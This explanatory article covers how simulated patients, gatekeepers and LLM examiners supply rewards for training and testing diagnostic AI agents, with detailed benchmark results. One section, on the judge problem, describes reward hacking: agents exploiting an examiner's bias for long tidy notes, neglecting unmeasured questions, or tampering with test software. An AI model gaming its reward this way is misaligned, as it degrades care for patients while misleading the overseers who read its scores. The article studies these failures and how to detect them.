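# Simulated patients and clinical environments as sources of reward for diagnostic AI

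## How a simulated consultation produces a reward

In research on diagnostic AI, a simulated patient is a language model that plays a patient and answers questions based on a written case. Developers use simulated patients to test, and increasingly to train, other language models that play the clinician. The clinician model, called the agent, takes a history over several messages, makes a diagnosis and often writes a plan of care. A score for the finished consultation can then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a number for each and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher. In many of these systems, another language model assigns the score.

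A partly trained model cannot safely practise on sick people, and stored medical records lack answers to questions the original doctor never asked. Diagnostic AI systems therefore train on simulated patients, which medical schools adopted decades earlier to solve a similar problem.

### Actors, scripts and the OSCE

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a medical educator at the University of Southern California, introduced "programmed patients", now usually called standardized patients. *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* recounts that his students wanted to practise their skills before using them on live patients. *Impact of Standardized Patient Programs on Pre-clinical Medical Students' Clinical Readiness* defines a standardized patient as a person trained to portray a real patient's symptoms, history and behaviour so consistently that every student has the same experience. In the 1970s Ronald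 Harden and colleagues developed the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which now relies heavily on standardized patients. Candidates rotate through timed stations, many with a standardized patient, and examiners mark each performance on a fixed checklist or rating scale.

The actor's script determines which information a candidate has to ask for. Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, filmed four stations of an OSCE that the Canadian province of Alberta uses to select foreign-trained doctors for residency posts. Each script contained an opening statement, which the actor gave unprompted, and further answers to give only if the candidate asked. An instruction to withhold answers until asked is a disclosure rule, and it lets the station test whether a candidate can obtain a list of symptoms as well as interpret it.

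A script can't cover every question, however. *Development and Implementation of an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes how surgical teachers told their actors to answer any unanticipated question with "no" or "don't remember". This keeps the station moving, but a "no" is also a clinical finding, and the writer of the case never considered it.

Actors also depart from what the script does cover. An earlier study that Baig and colleagues cite found that portrayals were 93.4% accurate. In their own recordings, six actors each played a woman with an ectopic pregnancy for six candidates. One actor volunteered details of the presenting complaint to every candidate and the other five never did, so some candidates were told what others had to ask for. Marking also varies, which is why *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* recommends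 training for examiners as well as actors. The actor and the examiner can even be the same person. According to *Simulated patient's feedback to improve communication skills of clerkship students*, simulated patients around the world now rate candidates' history-taking, examination and communication. A mark in an OSCE therefore already depends on the judgement of the case writer, the actor and the examiner.

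### The parts of the AI version

Language models first replaced actors as simulated patients in the training of human students. Li and Lebai Lutfi's *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (2026) reviews 39 studies of such systems, whose main advantages over actors are that they cost less and scale better. The studies reported that between 0.31% and 5% of the content was hallucinated, meaning false or irrelevant to the case. However, most of them tested only 10 to 50 students, and they differed in what they measured and how.

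When the learner is also a model, training needs far more patients than any pool of actors could play. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Google DeepMind and Google Research that uses about 57,000 cases, with several attempts at each. The system has most of the parts that recur across the field.

The case record is a hidden description of the patient, containing the history, the findings and the recorded diagnosis, which counts as correct. The simulated patient is a language model that answers from that record under a disclosure rule. The agent conducts the conversation and submits its conclusions. Some systems add a source of test results. In the benchmark AgentClinic, for example, the agent can request measurements. An examiner, usually another language model, marks the conversation or checks the diagnosis. An encounter is one complete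 run, from the first message to the submitted diagnosis or plan.

### A woman with swollen lips

The patient in one of the encounters that Liévin and colleagues print in full is Wendi, a fictional 33-year-old office administrator from Decatur, Illinois. Her lips began to swell late the previous night, and the swelling has worsened since. She has no hives or itching. Her record also includes personality scores of 100 for agreeableness and 25 for extraversion, and she answers politely in as few words as possible.

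The record also lists Wendi's lisinopril prescription as critical hidden information. A doctor had put her on the drug for high blood pressure two weeks earlier. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, and drugs in this class can cause angioedema, a swelling of the deeper layers of the skin that becomes dangerous if it reaches the airway. Treatment begins with stopping the drug, so the diagnosis depends on identifying it. Under the disclosure rule, the simulated patient must withhold the drug's name unless the clinician asks specifically for the name or class of her blood pressure medicine, and a general question about her medical history is not enough.

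The agent first asked about Wendi's breathing, tongue and throat to rule out an immediate emergency, and then about the timing and feel of the swelling. When it asked about prescription medicines, particularly for blood pressure, she said she took "a blood pressure pill". The agent asked for the exact name, and she gave the name and the two-week timing. After some further questions, it told her that a clinician would see her shortly and ended the conversation. It then used software commands to submit a diagnosis of lisinopril-induced angioedema, which it had not shared with Wendi, along with a recommendation for emergency care, a ranked list of eight possible explanations, and a plan to stop the drug at once and have a hospital monitor her airway.

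The design depends on keeping information apart. The same family of models, Google's Gemini, fills every role, and only the inputs differ.

| Role | Model | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the case record | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sampled age, personality and complaint, with findings from a diagnostic dataset | The course of a real patient's illness |
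| Simulated patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wendi's history, personality and disclosure rule; the conversation so far | The agent's reasoning, its submissions and the marking scheme |
| Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash at the start of training | The conversation and, in some cases, a chart with basic details | The record, the disclosure rule, the recorded diagnosis, and the results of any test it orders |
| Examiner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The record, plus the parts of the transcript and submissions that each criterion concerns | Any outcome for a patient, since there is none |

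The missing test results are a limitation that Liévin and colleagues acknowledge. Their agent can order an investigation in its plan, but the encounter ends before anything comes back. (For a separate test on cancer cases they did let it open the referring doctor's laboratory and imaging results.)

Wendi's encounter went as its designers intended, but it contains two errors. Her record lists one or two drinks at weekends, yet when the agent asked in a single message about cigarettes, alcohol and recreational drugs, she replied "No, nothing else." The record also contains an instruction to answer yes if the clinician asks whether she is consulting because of high blood pressure, although she has come about her lips. Neither error matters to this diagnosis. But the training set also includes cases whose diagnosis depends on a social or lifestyle fact, such as substance use that mimics a panic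 disorder. In one of those cases, a reply like Wendi's would have sent a careful agent towards the wrong answer.

### Why the reward comes at the end

In a consultation, the facts are fixed but mostly hidden, and what the agent can find out next depends on what it has already asked, whereas a written exam question presents everything at once and requires one response. The question about the drug's exact name, for example, made sense only after Wendi had mentioned a pill. Liévin and colleagues treat the consultation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential decisions with hidden information. The state is the patient's illness and history, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step, the agent takes an action, either sending a message or submitting a document, and receives an observation, usually the patient's reply. The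 reward depends on the whole sequence.

The agent also has to decide when to stop. Clinicians call it premature closure when a doctor settles on a first idea and ends the enquiry too early. Liévin and colleagues argue that examples of good individual replies cannot teach a model to avoid this, because no single reply shows when the history is complete. They therefore score the whole encounter, which may run to 60 messages and eight software commands, whereas several comparable systems stop at 12 turns or fewer. Each encounter receives one score between −3 and 3, based on the examiner's marks minus penalties for unsafe or faulty conduct.

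A single number gives very little information about a twenty-turn conversation. The usual way to learn from it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each receives a reward. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. An older method, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate the reward an attempt should receive. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

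Suppose an agent makes four attempts at Wendi's case and the examiner gives them these (invented) rewards. The rewards average 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.92.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the drug's name, diagnoses lisinopril-induced angioedema, sends Wendi to emergency care | 2.6 | +1.09 |
| 2 | Reaches the same diagnosis but leaves the follow-up vague | 2.2 | +0.65 |
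| 3 | Stops at "a blood pressure pill" and ranks a drug reaction third | 1.4 | −0.22 |
| 4 | Diagnoses a food allergy and advises an antihistamine at home | 0.2 | −1.53 |

Training now makes the text the model produced in attempts 1 and 2 more probable and the text from attempts 3 and 4 less probable. To limit the change, GRPO clips the update so that a single step gains nothing from pushing a probability very far, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference version of itself.

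In its basic form, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, in an attempt. If attempt 1 also included a pointless question about dental work, that question would get the same advantage as the one about the drug. Training distinguishes the two only over many cases. Asking for a drug's name appears more often in attempts that score above their group's average, while the dental question appears about equally often above and below it, so the updates for the dental question roughly cancel.

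GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so their spread matters as much as their level. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the case contributes nothing to training. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points to this weakness on hard problems, where most attempts score zero. When rewards are nearly tied, GRPO gives full weight to small differences in an examiner's marks that may be noise. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, a smaller standard deviation makes for a larger advantage. Rewards of 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.04 therefore yield the same advantages as three wrong diagnoses at 0 and one right one at 1.

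### The judge problem and reward hacking

All of this arithmetic takes the rewards as given. When a language model awards them, its marks will differ in places from those that experts would give, and an agent that trains on the marks learns the difference along with the medicine. This is the judge problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

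score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers preferences such as those for long answers or flattery. In GRPO, only bias that varies between attempts distorts training. If the examiner in the example had added 1.5 to all four rewards, the advantages would not have changed. Suppose instead that it overrates long, tidy notes and adds 1.5 to attempt 4, the only attempt that contains one. That attempt, which mistook a drug reaction for a food allergy, now scores 1.7 and overtakes attempt 3. Its advantage rises from −1.53 to −0.60, while that of attempt 3 falls from −0.22 to −1.25. Training now discourages the better attempt about twice as strongly as the dangerous one. An agent can also produce more of whatever the examiner overrates.

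Liévin and colleagues found something similar in one of their automated evaluations. On 97 cases, they compared its scores with the preferences of clinicians who did not know which agent was which. The trained agent's score had risen by a median of 0.61 on a five-point scale where the clinicians preferred it, and by 0.31 where they did not. The larger rise in the first group shows that the scores carried some information, but they also favoured the trained agent, which the team attributes to having trained it against similar automated scores.

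Reward hacking is the damaging form of this, in which the reward rises while performance on the task it was meant to measure does not. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires performance on the true objective to fall. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) groups several mechanisms under the term, among them exploiting a learned reward, tampering with the software that runs the test, and neglecting whatever goes unmeasured. It warns against pooling them into a single rate. The agent need not intend to cheat. In a consultation, for example, it could stop asking about family history because no case depends on it and no criterion mentions it.

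Showing reward hacking requires a second measure that is better than the reward, and how good that measure can be depends on the subject. For mathematics problems with known solutions, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and reports exploitation once their share is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two successive checks. Where no answer key exists, researchers use more judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from a different family grade the same responses again. A uniformly generous judge raises all its scores, but that cannot make the stronger judge's scores fall while its own rise, so such a divergence is good evidence of hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three leading models and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Compared with human graders in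 medicine and science, these models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, which is about as well as human graders agree with one another. Neither paper treats its stronger judges as the truth.

A case like Wendi's seems to avoid the need for a judge, because her diagnosis was in the record before the agent sent its first message. Comparing "lisinopril-induced angioedema" with that diagnosis takes far less judgement than deciding whether a consultation was good. But one language model both wrote and checked the record, a second controlled what Wendi would admit to and got her drinking wrong, and the examiner marked the agent against the first model's record. It remains unclear whether a simulated patient removes the judge from the reward or adds more places where a model's judgement enters it, through the case, the patient and the marking scheme.

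## Benchmarks in which language models play patient and examiner

A language model wrote Wendi's case. CRAFT-MD, AgentClinic and Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark instead start from cases that already had an accepted answer, most of them from licensing-exam questions, hospital records and a medical journal. The recorded diagnosis is therefore less doubtful, but language models still control most of what happens between the opening complaint and the score. The three benchmarks only test agents, but their scores could also serve as rewards.

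The models tested on CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The results are still useful for showing how much the same model's score changed when the designers altered the set-up around it.

### One case in four forms

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, built CRAFT-MD to measure how much worse a model does when it has to ask for the facts. They collected 2,000 vignettes, each a paragraph describing a patient to diagnose. Of these, 1,800 came from MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and 100 from an online dermatology question bank. Three dermatologists wrote the last 100, partly because models might have memorized published cases.

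The agent then diagnoses each case in four formats. In the first, it reads the whole vignette. In the second, it questions a simulated patient that has been given the vignette, one question at a time, until it announces a final diagnosis. In the third, it sees only the patient's opening reply. In the fourth, it reads a GPT-3.5 summary of everything the patient revealed in the full conversation. In each format, it answers once with four options to choose from and once without any. The results for a 2023 version of GPT-4 were as follows.

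| What GPT-4 received | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Full conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Patient's opening reply only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With options, the conversation lowered GPT-4's score by about 19 points. Replacing it with a one-paragraph summary of only what the patient said (the summary row) recovered about four of those points, so piecing together scattered answers was a small part of the problem. The other 15 points were probably lost because some facts never reached the agent, although GPT-3.5 may also have left out some detail when summarizing.

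An agent can miss a fact because it asked badly or because the set-up gave it no good way to ask. Some vignettes contain examination findings and laboratory results, but the agent's instructions list age, sex, symptoms, medical history, medication and family history as its topics. The simulated patient must also answer in one sentence of lay language, as someone with no medical knowledge, and so cannot easily report a blood count. When *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* adapted CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery questions, it added a separate "system" model that supplies objective findings on request. Part of the 19 points may therefore be due to the lack of a good way to request such findings rather than to the agent's skill.

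Dermatologists reviewed 180 of the conversations. The simulated patient almost always answered accurately when the vignette covered the question, and its answers were relevant and complete 94.25% of the time. Incomplete answers usually followed a message with several questions, as when Wendi denied her weekend drinks. When a question went beyond the vignette, the patient either replied that the information was unavailable or denied the symptom. Such a denial is an invented finding, like the "no" that surgical teachers scripted for their actors. Johri and colleagues accept that these denials may have lowered the agents' scores.

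### Four roles and twenty turns

AgentClinic gives test results a source of their own. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentClinic*, describe an encounter with four language models in it. Before it begins, GPT-4 converts a source case into a structured file, which the team checks by hand, and the software divides the file among the roles:

- The agent, which they call the doctor, gets a one-line objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain and palpitations.
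- The simulated patient gets the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis.
- A measurement model gets the examination findings and test results.
- The examiner, called the moderator, gets the recorded diagnosis.

The main set has 215 cases from MedQA. Other cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymized hospital records, and from 120 image challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Further sets cover nine specialties and seven languages.

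The agent has 20 turns, and each question or test order uses one. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of the MedQA cases correctly with 20 turns. Its accuracy fell to 38% with 15 turns and 25% with 10, partly because it sometimes ran out of turns without offering a diagnosis. Accuracy was also lower with more turns, at 48% with 25 and 43% with 30, perhaps because the model handled the longer transcript less well.

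Schmidgall and colleagues report that moving from MedQA's written questions to dialogue in AgentClinic could cut a model's accuracy to less than a tenth of its original level. The move also takes away the answer options that come with the written questions. CRAFT-MD measures the two changes separately. Removing the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points on the full vignette, while switching to conversation lowered it by 19. Missing information plays some part in AgentClinic's lower scores too. In a sample of GPT-4's encounters, the agent had obtained 67% of the relevant facts on average, 72% when it reached the right diagnosis and 63% when it did not.

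The team also changed the model playing the patient while keeping GPT-4 as the doctor agent. Accuracy was 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model. In the transcripts, GPT-3.5 tended to rephrase the doctor's question as a plain denial, whereas GPT-4 was more likely to add new details, such as two recent colds and a stomach bug. The project page for *AgentClinic* (2026) describes performance as varying substantially with the patient model. "Substantially" is a little strong for differences of four and six points on 215 cases, when the reported margin on GPT-4's own score was 3.3 points. Still, the team's advice to test an agent against several patient models is sensible.

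Later studies have not always used the original models for the patient, measurement and moderator roles. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) ran all three on GPT-4o-mini, on the grounds that these roles were simpler. It reports 29.2% for newer agent systems on the journal's image cases, below the 37.2% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the original experiments. Because the two scores come from different environments, they cannot show whether agents improved.

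### Instructed biases

Schmidgall and colleagues used the same set-up to study prejudice and faulty reasoning. They defined 23 biases and added one at a time to the instructions of the agent or the patient. Some were cognitive biases. With recency bias, the agent favours a diagnosis it recently made in a similar patient, and with self-diagnosis bias, the patient believes after reading online that the symptoms mean cancer. Others were implicit biases, meaning unconscious associations about groups of people. In one, the patient distrusts the doctor's judgement because of the doctor's sexual orientation.

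GPT-4's accuracy changed little. It was 52% without a bias, 48% when the patient had a cognitive bias (a difference of about nine cases out of 215), and above 50% in the other conditions. Mixtral's accuracy fell further, from 37% to 29% when the agent had a cognitive bias. In its transcripts, the agent fixed on a recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms that came up later.

In their 2024 preprint, Schmidgall and colleagues are cautious about concluding that GPT-4 resists bias, because it openly refused the instruction to act biased in 25 of the 215 dialogues on gender bias. They also noted that its dialogues under implicit bias contained no observable bias. A stable score may therefore mean that the model never played the part, in which case the experiment cannot show what a biased consultation would do to the diagnosis.

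After each encounter, the simulated patient also rated three things from 1 to 10: its confidence in the doctor, its willingness to follow the treatment and its willingness to return. The biases had large effects on these ratings. Self-diagnosing patients reported 4.7 points less confidence, and patients with a bias about education gave low ratings on all three questions. However, the instruction that made the patient distrustful still applied when it gave the ratings. A low rating could therefore result from the instruction rather than from anything the doctor did, which would make these ratings a poor reward.

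### Test results that nobody measured

AgentClinic's measurement model reads from stored results, but it doesn't always return what the agent needs. Three medically qualified members of the team rated 20 dialogues and gave the measurements an average of 6.3 out of 10 for accuracy and realism. One comment was that a blood count came back with only two of its values. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest replacing the model with a database, which would prevent invented or missing values for any test in the file, but no file contains every test an agent might order.

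In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft AI built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark from 304 consecutive teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each step it can ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the encounter.

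OpenAI's o4-mini answers every request, in a role that Nori and colleagues call the gatekeeper. It replies in clinical language, more like a medical record than a patient, and holds the entire case file, including the diagnosis. Physicians wrote its disclosure rules. It must refuse vague requests such as "blood work", but it can answer a request for a complete blood count. It may not interpret results. If a finding would settle the diagnosis by itself, the gatekeeper may release it only when the agent orders the exact test that produces it.

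In pilot runs, physicians and models often asked for things the published case did not mention, and the gatekeeper replied "Not Available". An agent could infer from this reply that the original doctors had never needed that test and that its line of enquiry was probably wrong. The reply also penalized reasonable routes to the diagnosis that the original doctors did not take. The team therefore told the gatekeeper to invent a realistic result, consistent with the rest of the case, and not to mark it as invented.

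One printed transcript shows how much a diagnosis can depend on these invented findings. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and her scans show thickened tissue around the kidneys, heart and aorta. The agent is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own diagnostic system. Its initial hypothesis was IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition that can thicken tissue in several organs, and it ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The gatekeeper returned 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range. MAI-DxO then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissue, to the top of its list. It ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All three results pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, the recorded diagnosis.

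The transcript labels each reply as real or synthetic, but the agent did not see these labels. The mutation result was real, while the IgG4 level, biopsy report and X-ray findings were synthetic. The normal IgG4 level that turned MAI-DxO away from its first idea therefore came from a model that had access to the diagnosis. The mutation is strong evidence, so MAI-DxO might have reached the diagnosis anyway, but this encounter cannot settle that.

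A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and synthetic, for hints of the diagnosis, results of tests the agent had not ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings released too soon. They flagged eight replies and, after discussion, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. The review is good evidence that the gatekeeper followed its rules, but weaker evidence that the invented results resemble what a laboratory would have found, because nobody ran those tests on those patients. Real results are sometimes falsely normal or inconclusive. A model that is given the diagnosis and must stay consistent with it will probably produce the textbook result more often, which would make the simulated case easier than the real one.

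### When a diagnosis counts as right

Because two doctors may name the same disease differently, all three benchmarks use a language model to compare the agent's diagnosis with the recorded one. The model's instructions are very different in each benchmark.

AgentClinic's moderator is given the two texts and must answer only yes or no to whether they describe the same disease. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 first extracts the name of a single diagnosis from the agent's reply, and a reply with several competing diagnoses scores zero. GPT-4 then compares that name with the recorded one. Under its rule for subtypes, "lymphoma" counts as correct when the record has "Hodgkin's lymphoma", but "Hodgkin's lymphoma" counts as wrong when the record has only "lymphoma", because the vignette may not support the more specific diagnosis.

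In the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, OpenAI's o3 reads the case file and assigns a score from 1 to 5 using a rubric that physicians wrote.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clinically identical to the recorded diagnosis, or strictly more specific |
| 4 | Core disease right, with a minor detail missing or slightly off; treatment would stay much the same |
| 3 | Right general category, but with an error that would change the investigation or outlook |
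| 2 | Only superficial features in common; would misdirect the investigation |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on it would probably cause harm |

A score of 4 or more counts as correct. This scheme would probably reverse the verdicts on the two lymphoma answers. "Hodgkin's lymphoma" for a recorded "lymphoma" is more specific and could earn a 5, while plain "lymphoma" for a recorded "Hodgkin's lymphoma" omits a detail that affects treatment and could earn a 3. Used as a reward, CRAFT-MD's rule would favour stopping at the broad category, while Microsoft's would favour giving a more specific diagnosis.

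Experts checked two of these examiners directly. In CRAFT-MD, the grader agreed with dermatologists 93.35% of the time. Nori and colleagues had in-house physicians grade 56 diagnoses from their most accurate system and 56 from doctors, then compared these grades with those of their examiner, o3. They measured agreement on whether each diagnosis was correct using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The whole difference comes from five disagreements, and in four of them the physicians thought o3 had been too strict. There is no sign in this small sample that o3 was lenient towards the system, even though o3 also powered it.

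Schmidgall and colleagues justify using a language model as AgentClinic's moderator with earlier research in which strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. That research tested preferences between chatbot answers, whereas the moderator decides whether two diagnoses name the same disease. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the results would change with a different moderator model or differently worded instructions.

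Even a perfect comparison with the recorded diagnosis works only if the case has one right answer. Some of CRAFT-MD's public dermatology vignettes had several plausible diagnoses once the answer options were removed, and the experts decided that these vignettes needed more detail. The original exam questions worked because the other three options were wrong, but without those options an agent can give a defensible diagnosis and still be marked wrong.

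### Doctors under the same rules

AgentClinic's human comparison is too small to show whether physicians or the models do better. Three physicians worked under the same instructions and limits as the models and averaged 54%, with a reported spread of ±28.5 points. Eight of the eleven models tested scored within that range.

Microsoft's comparison is larger and much better known for its headline result that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees on the next question or test, or on a diagnosis.

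The benchmark also adds up what each investigation would cost. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, however many questions it contains. For tests, a language model translates each order into American billing codes, and the software looks up their prices at a large US health system. If no code fits, a language model estimates the price. This happened for less than 2% of tests.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
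|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o (a 2024 model) | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and practised in the US or the UK. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, although the journal picks its cases for difficulty and many would normally go to a specialist. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, mainly because a search might have turned up the published case. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the models' figures in the table cover all 304. The models did slightly better on the recent cases, so this does not explain the gap. Nori and colleagues asked the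 physicians to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The physicians also made requests one at a time, while the models could send several together, but MAI-DxO's accuracy stayed at 83.9% when the team imposed the same restriction on it.

Under these conditions, 19.9% is a fair measure of how generalists do on specialist puzzles from memory, but a poor guide to how often doctors with colleagues and reference books would reach the right diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They add that none of their patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

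The comparison between o3 alone and o3 inside MAI-DxO is cleaner, since both were tested with the same gatekeeper, judge and price list. MAI-DxO's clearest advantage was its lower cost. Without a budget limit, it was three points more accurate than plain o3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Combining several panels produced a larger gain, which was significant. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 ordered a brain scan and an EEG and wrongly diagnosed antibiotic poisoning, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer, the gatekeeper confirmed it, and a test for toxic alcohols completed the diagnosis for $795.

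### Where a model decides

For each design, the table lists the points where a language model other than the agent under test makes a decision that can change a score.

| Stage | AgentClinic | CRAFT-MD | Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the case | GPT-4 converts the source into a case file and translates the foreign-language versions | GPT-4 assigns the medical specialty, which the agent's instructions then name | The gatekeeper works from the published case |
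| Answering questions | The simulated patient chooses what to reveal | The simulated patient chooses what to reveal, and denies or declines what the vignette lacks | The gatekeeper accepts or refuses the question, then reveals or invents an answer |
| Reporting tests | The measurement model chooses which results to return | The simulated patient holds any results | The gatekeeper accepts or refuses the order, then reports or invents a result |
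| Rewriting the conversation | None | GPT-3.5 writes the summary, in one of the four forms | None |
| Reading the agent's answer | The moderator finds the diagnosis in free text | GPT-4 extracts one diagnosis or records none or several | The judge reads the submitted diagnosis |
| Comparing diagnoses | The moderator answers yes or no | GPT-4 answers yes or no under the subtype rule | The judge gives 1 to 5, and 4 passes |
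| Other scores | The simulated patient rates the doctor | None | A model assigns billing codes and estimates missing prices |

Only one or two rows concern the recorded diagnosis. Most of the others describe decisions that determine what the agent could have known when it answered. The most direct way to measure how much such a decision matters is to replace the model that makes it and rerun the encounters. Schmidgall and colleagues did this for the patient but not for the moderator.

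AgentClinic also includes a modest form of learning from these scores, through a tool that gives the agent a memory across cases. When the agent's diagnosis matches the recorded one, it writes a short note on the reasoning that worked, and it retrieves similar notes in later cases. With a notebook of this kind, Llama 3's accuracy rose by 19.7 points to 41.1%, although GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool tested. This is not reinforcement learning, because the model's weights don't change, but the comparison with the recorded diagnosis determines which reasoning the agent keeps. If the comparison wrongly accepts a diagnosis, the agent saves the faulty reasoning as a success.

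## The argument that a known diagnosis removes the judge

A recorded diagnosis looks like a much safer source of reward than a mark for a whole consultation, because the agent cannot change it by writing more polished notes. Developers call such rewards "verifiable", a term they also use in mathematics, where software can check an answer exactly. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a pathology agent, although the system's verifier is a language model.

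The argument that a known diagnosis removes the judge has four premises:

1. Each case has a correct diagnosis, which the developers know before the encounter starts.
2. The simulated patient reports the case as a real patient would.
3. Matching the agent's answer to the recorded diagnosis takes little judgement.
4. An agent that does better in simulation also does better with patients.

If all four premises hold, a higher reward means a better diagnostician, and nobody has to rely on an AI judge's opinion. If any fails, the reward can rise even if diagnosis doesn't improve. Premises 2 and 4 depend on how real patients behave and how well the agent does with them, while premises 1 and 3 depend on how developers obtain their cases and check the answers.

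### Who writes the case

Hospital records describe real patients, but the diagnoses in them are still doctors' conclusions. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained an agent called DiagAgent on cases from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied some of AgentClinic's cases. The recorded diagnosis is the one the doctors wrote at discharge, after seeing the results from the whole stay. It is good evidence of what was wrong with the patient, but if the doctors were mistaken, the agent is rewarded for repeating their mistake.

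A discharge note also needs a lot of editing before it becomes a question with one answer. Some notes list several conditions, so Qiu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, build each case around a single primary one. The same model removed patients whose discharge diagnosis already appeared in their history, many of whom had been diagnosed elsewhere before transferring, and wrote the opening summary that the agent sees. A further filter discarded summaries that revealed the diagnosis. This produced 15,324 training cases.

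Cases written by a language model reverse the order, starting with the diagnosis rather than the patient. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), a Google study whose first author also led AgentClinic, describes an agent that conducts first psychiatric interviews. For each training case, software randomly draws a diagnosis and a presenting concern, weighted by how common they are, and then an age, a personality and a way of talking. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a patient to match.

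A simulated patient's diagnosis cannot be wrong in one sense, because there is no real patient to check it against, but the symptoms may fit another disorder equally well. An agent that names the other disorder then loses reward despite sound reasoning. In ResidencyRL, software draws only the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies the diagnosis and the rest of the case. DDXPlus, the dataset behind ResidencyRL's findings, is itself a collection of synthetic cases.

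| Training cases | Who settled the diagnosis | Who checked the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: 15,324 from hospital records | Hospital doctors, with DeepSeek-V3 choosing one where there were several | Automated filters; the team also picked 1,000 good cases by hand for the first stage of training |
| Hua and colleagues: 959 from a pathology journal and a teaching site | The pathologists who presented the case | The team, after GPT-4 had extracted the details |
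| Liévin and colleagues: about 57,000 generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A separate run of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Schmidgall and colleagues (psychiatry): 48,243 generated | A random draw, with details from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Automated checks, with no individual review by clinicians |

In ResidencyRL, a model checks each case for internal consistency, realism, the quality of the list of possible diagnoses, fit with the patient's demographics, and completeness. It can then accept, correct or reject the case. Liévin and colleagues report that this check catches errors such as diagnoses that are impossible at the patient's age. It does not catch everything, since Wendi's record still contained the instruction to say that she had come about her blood pressure.

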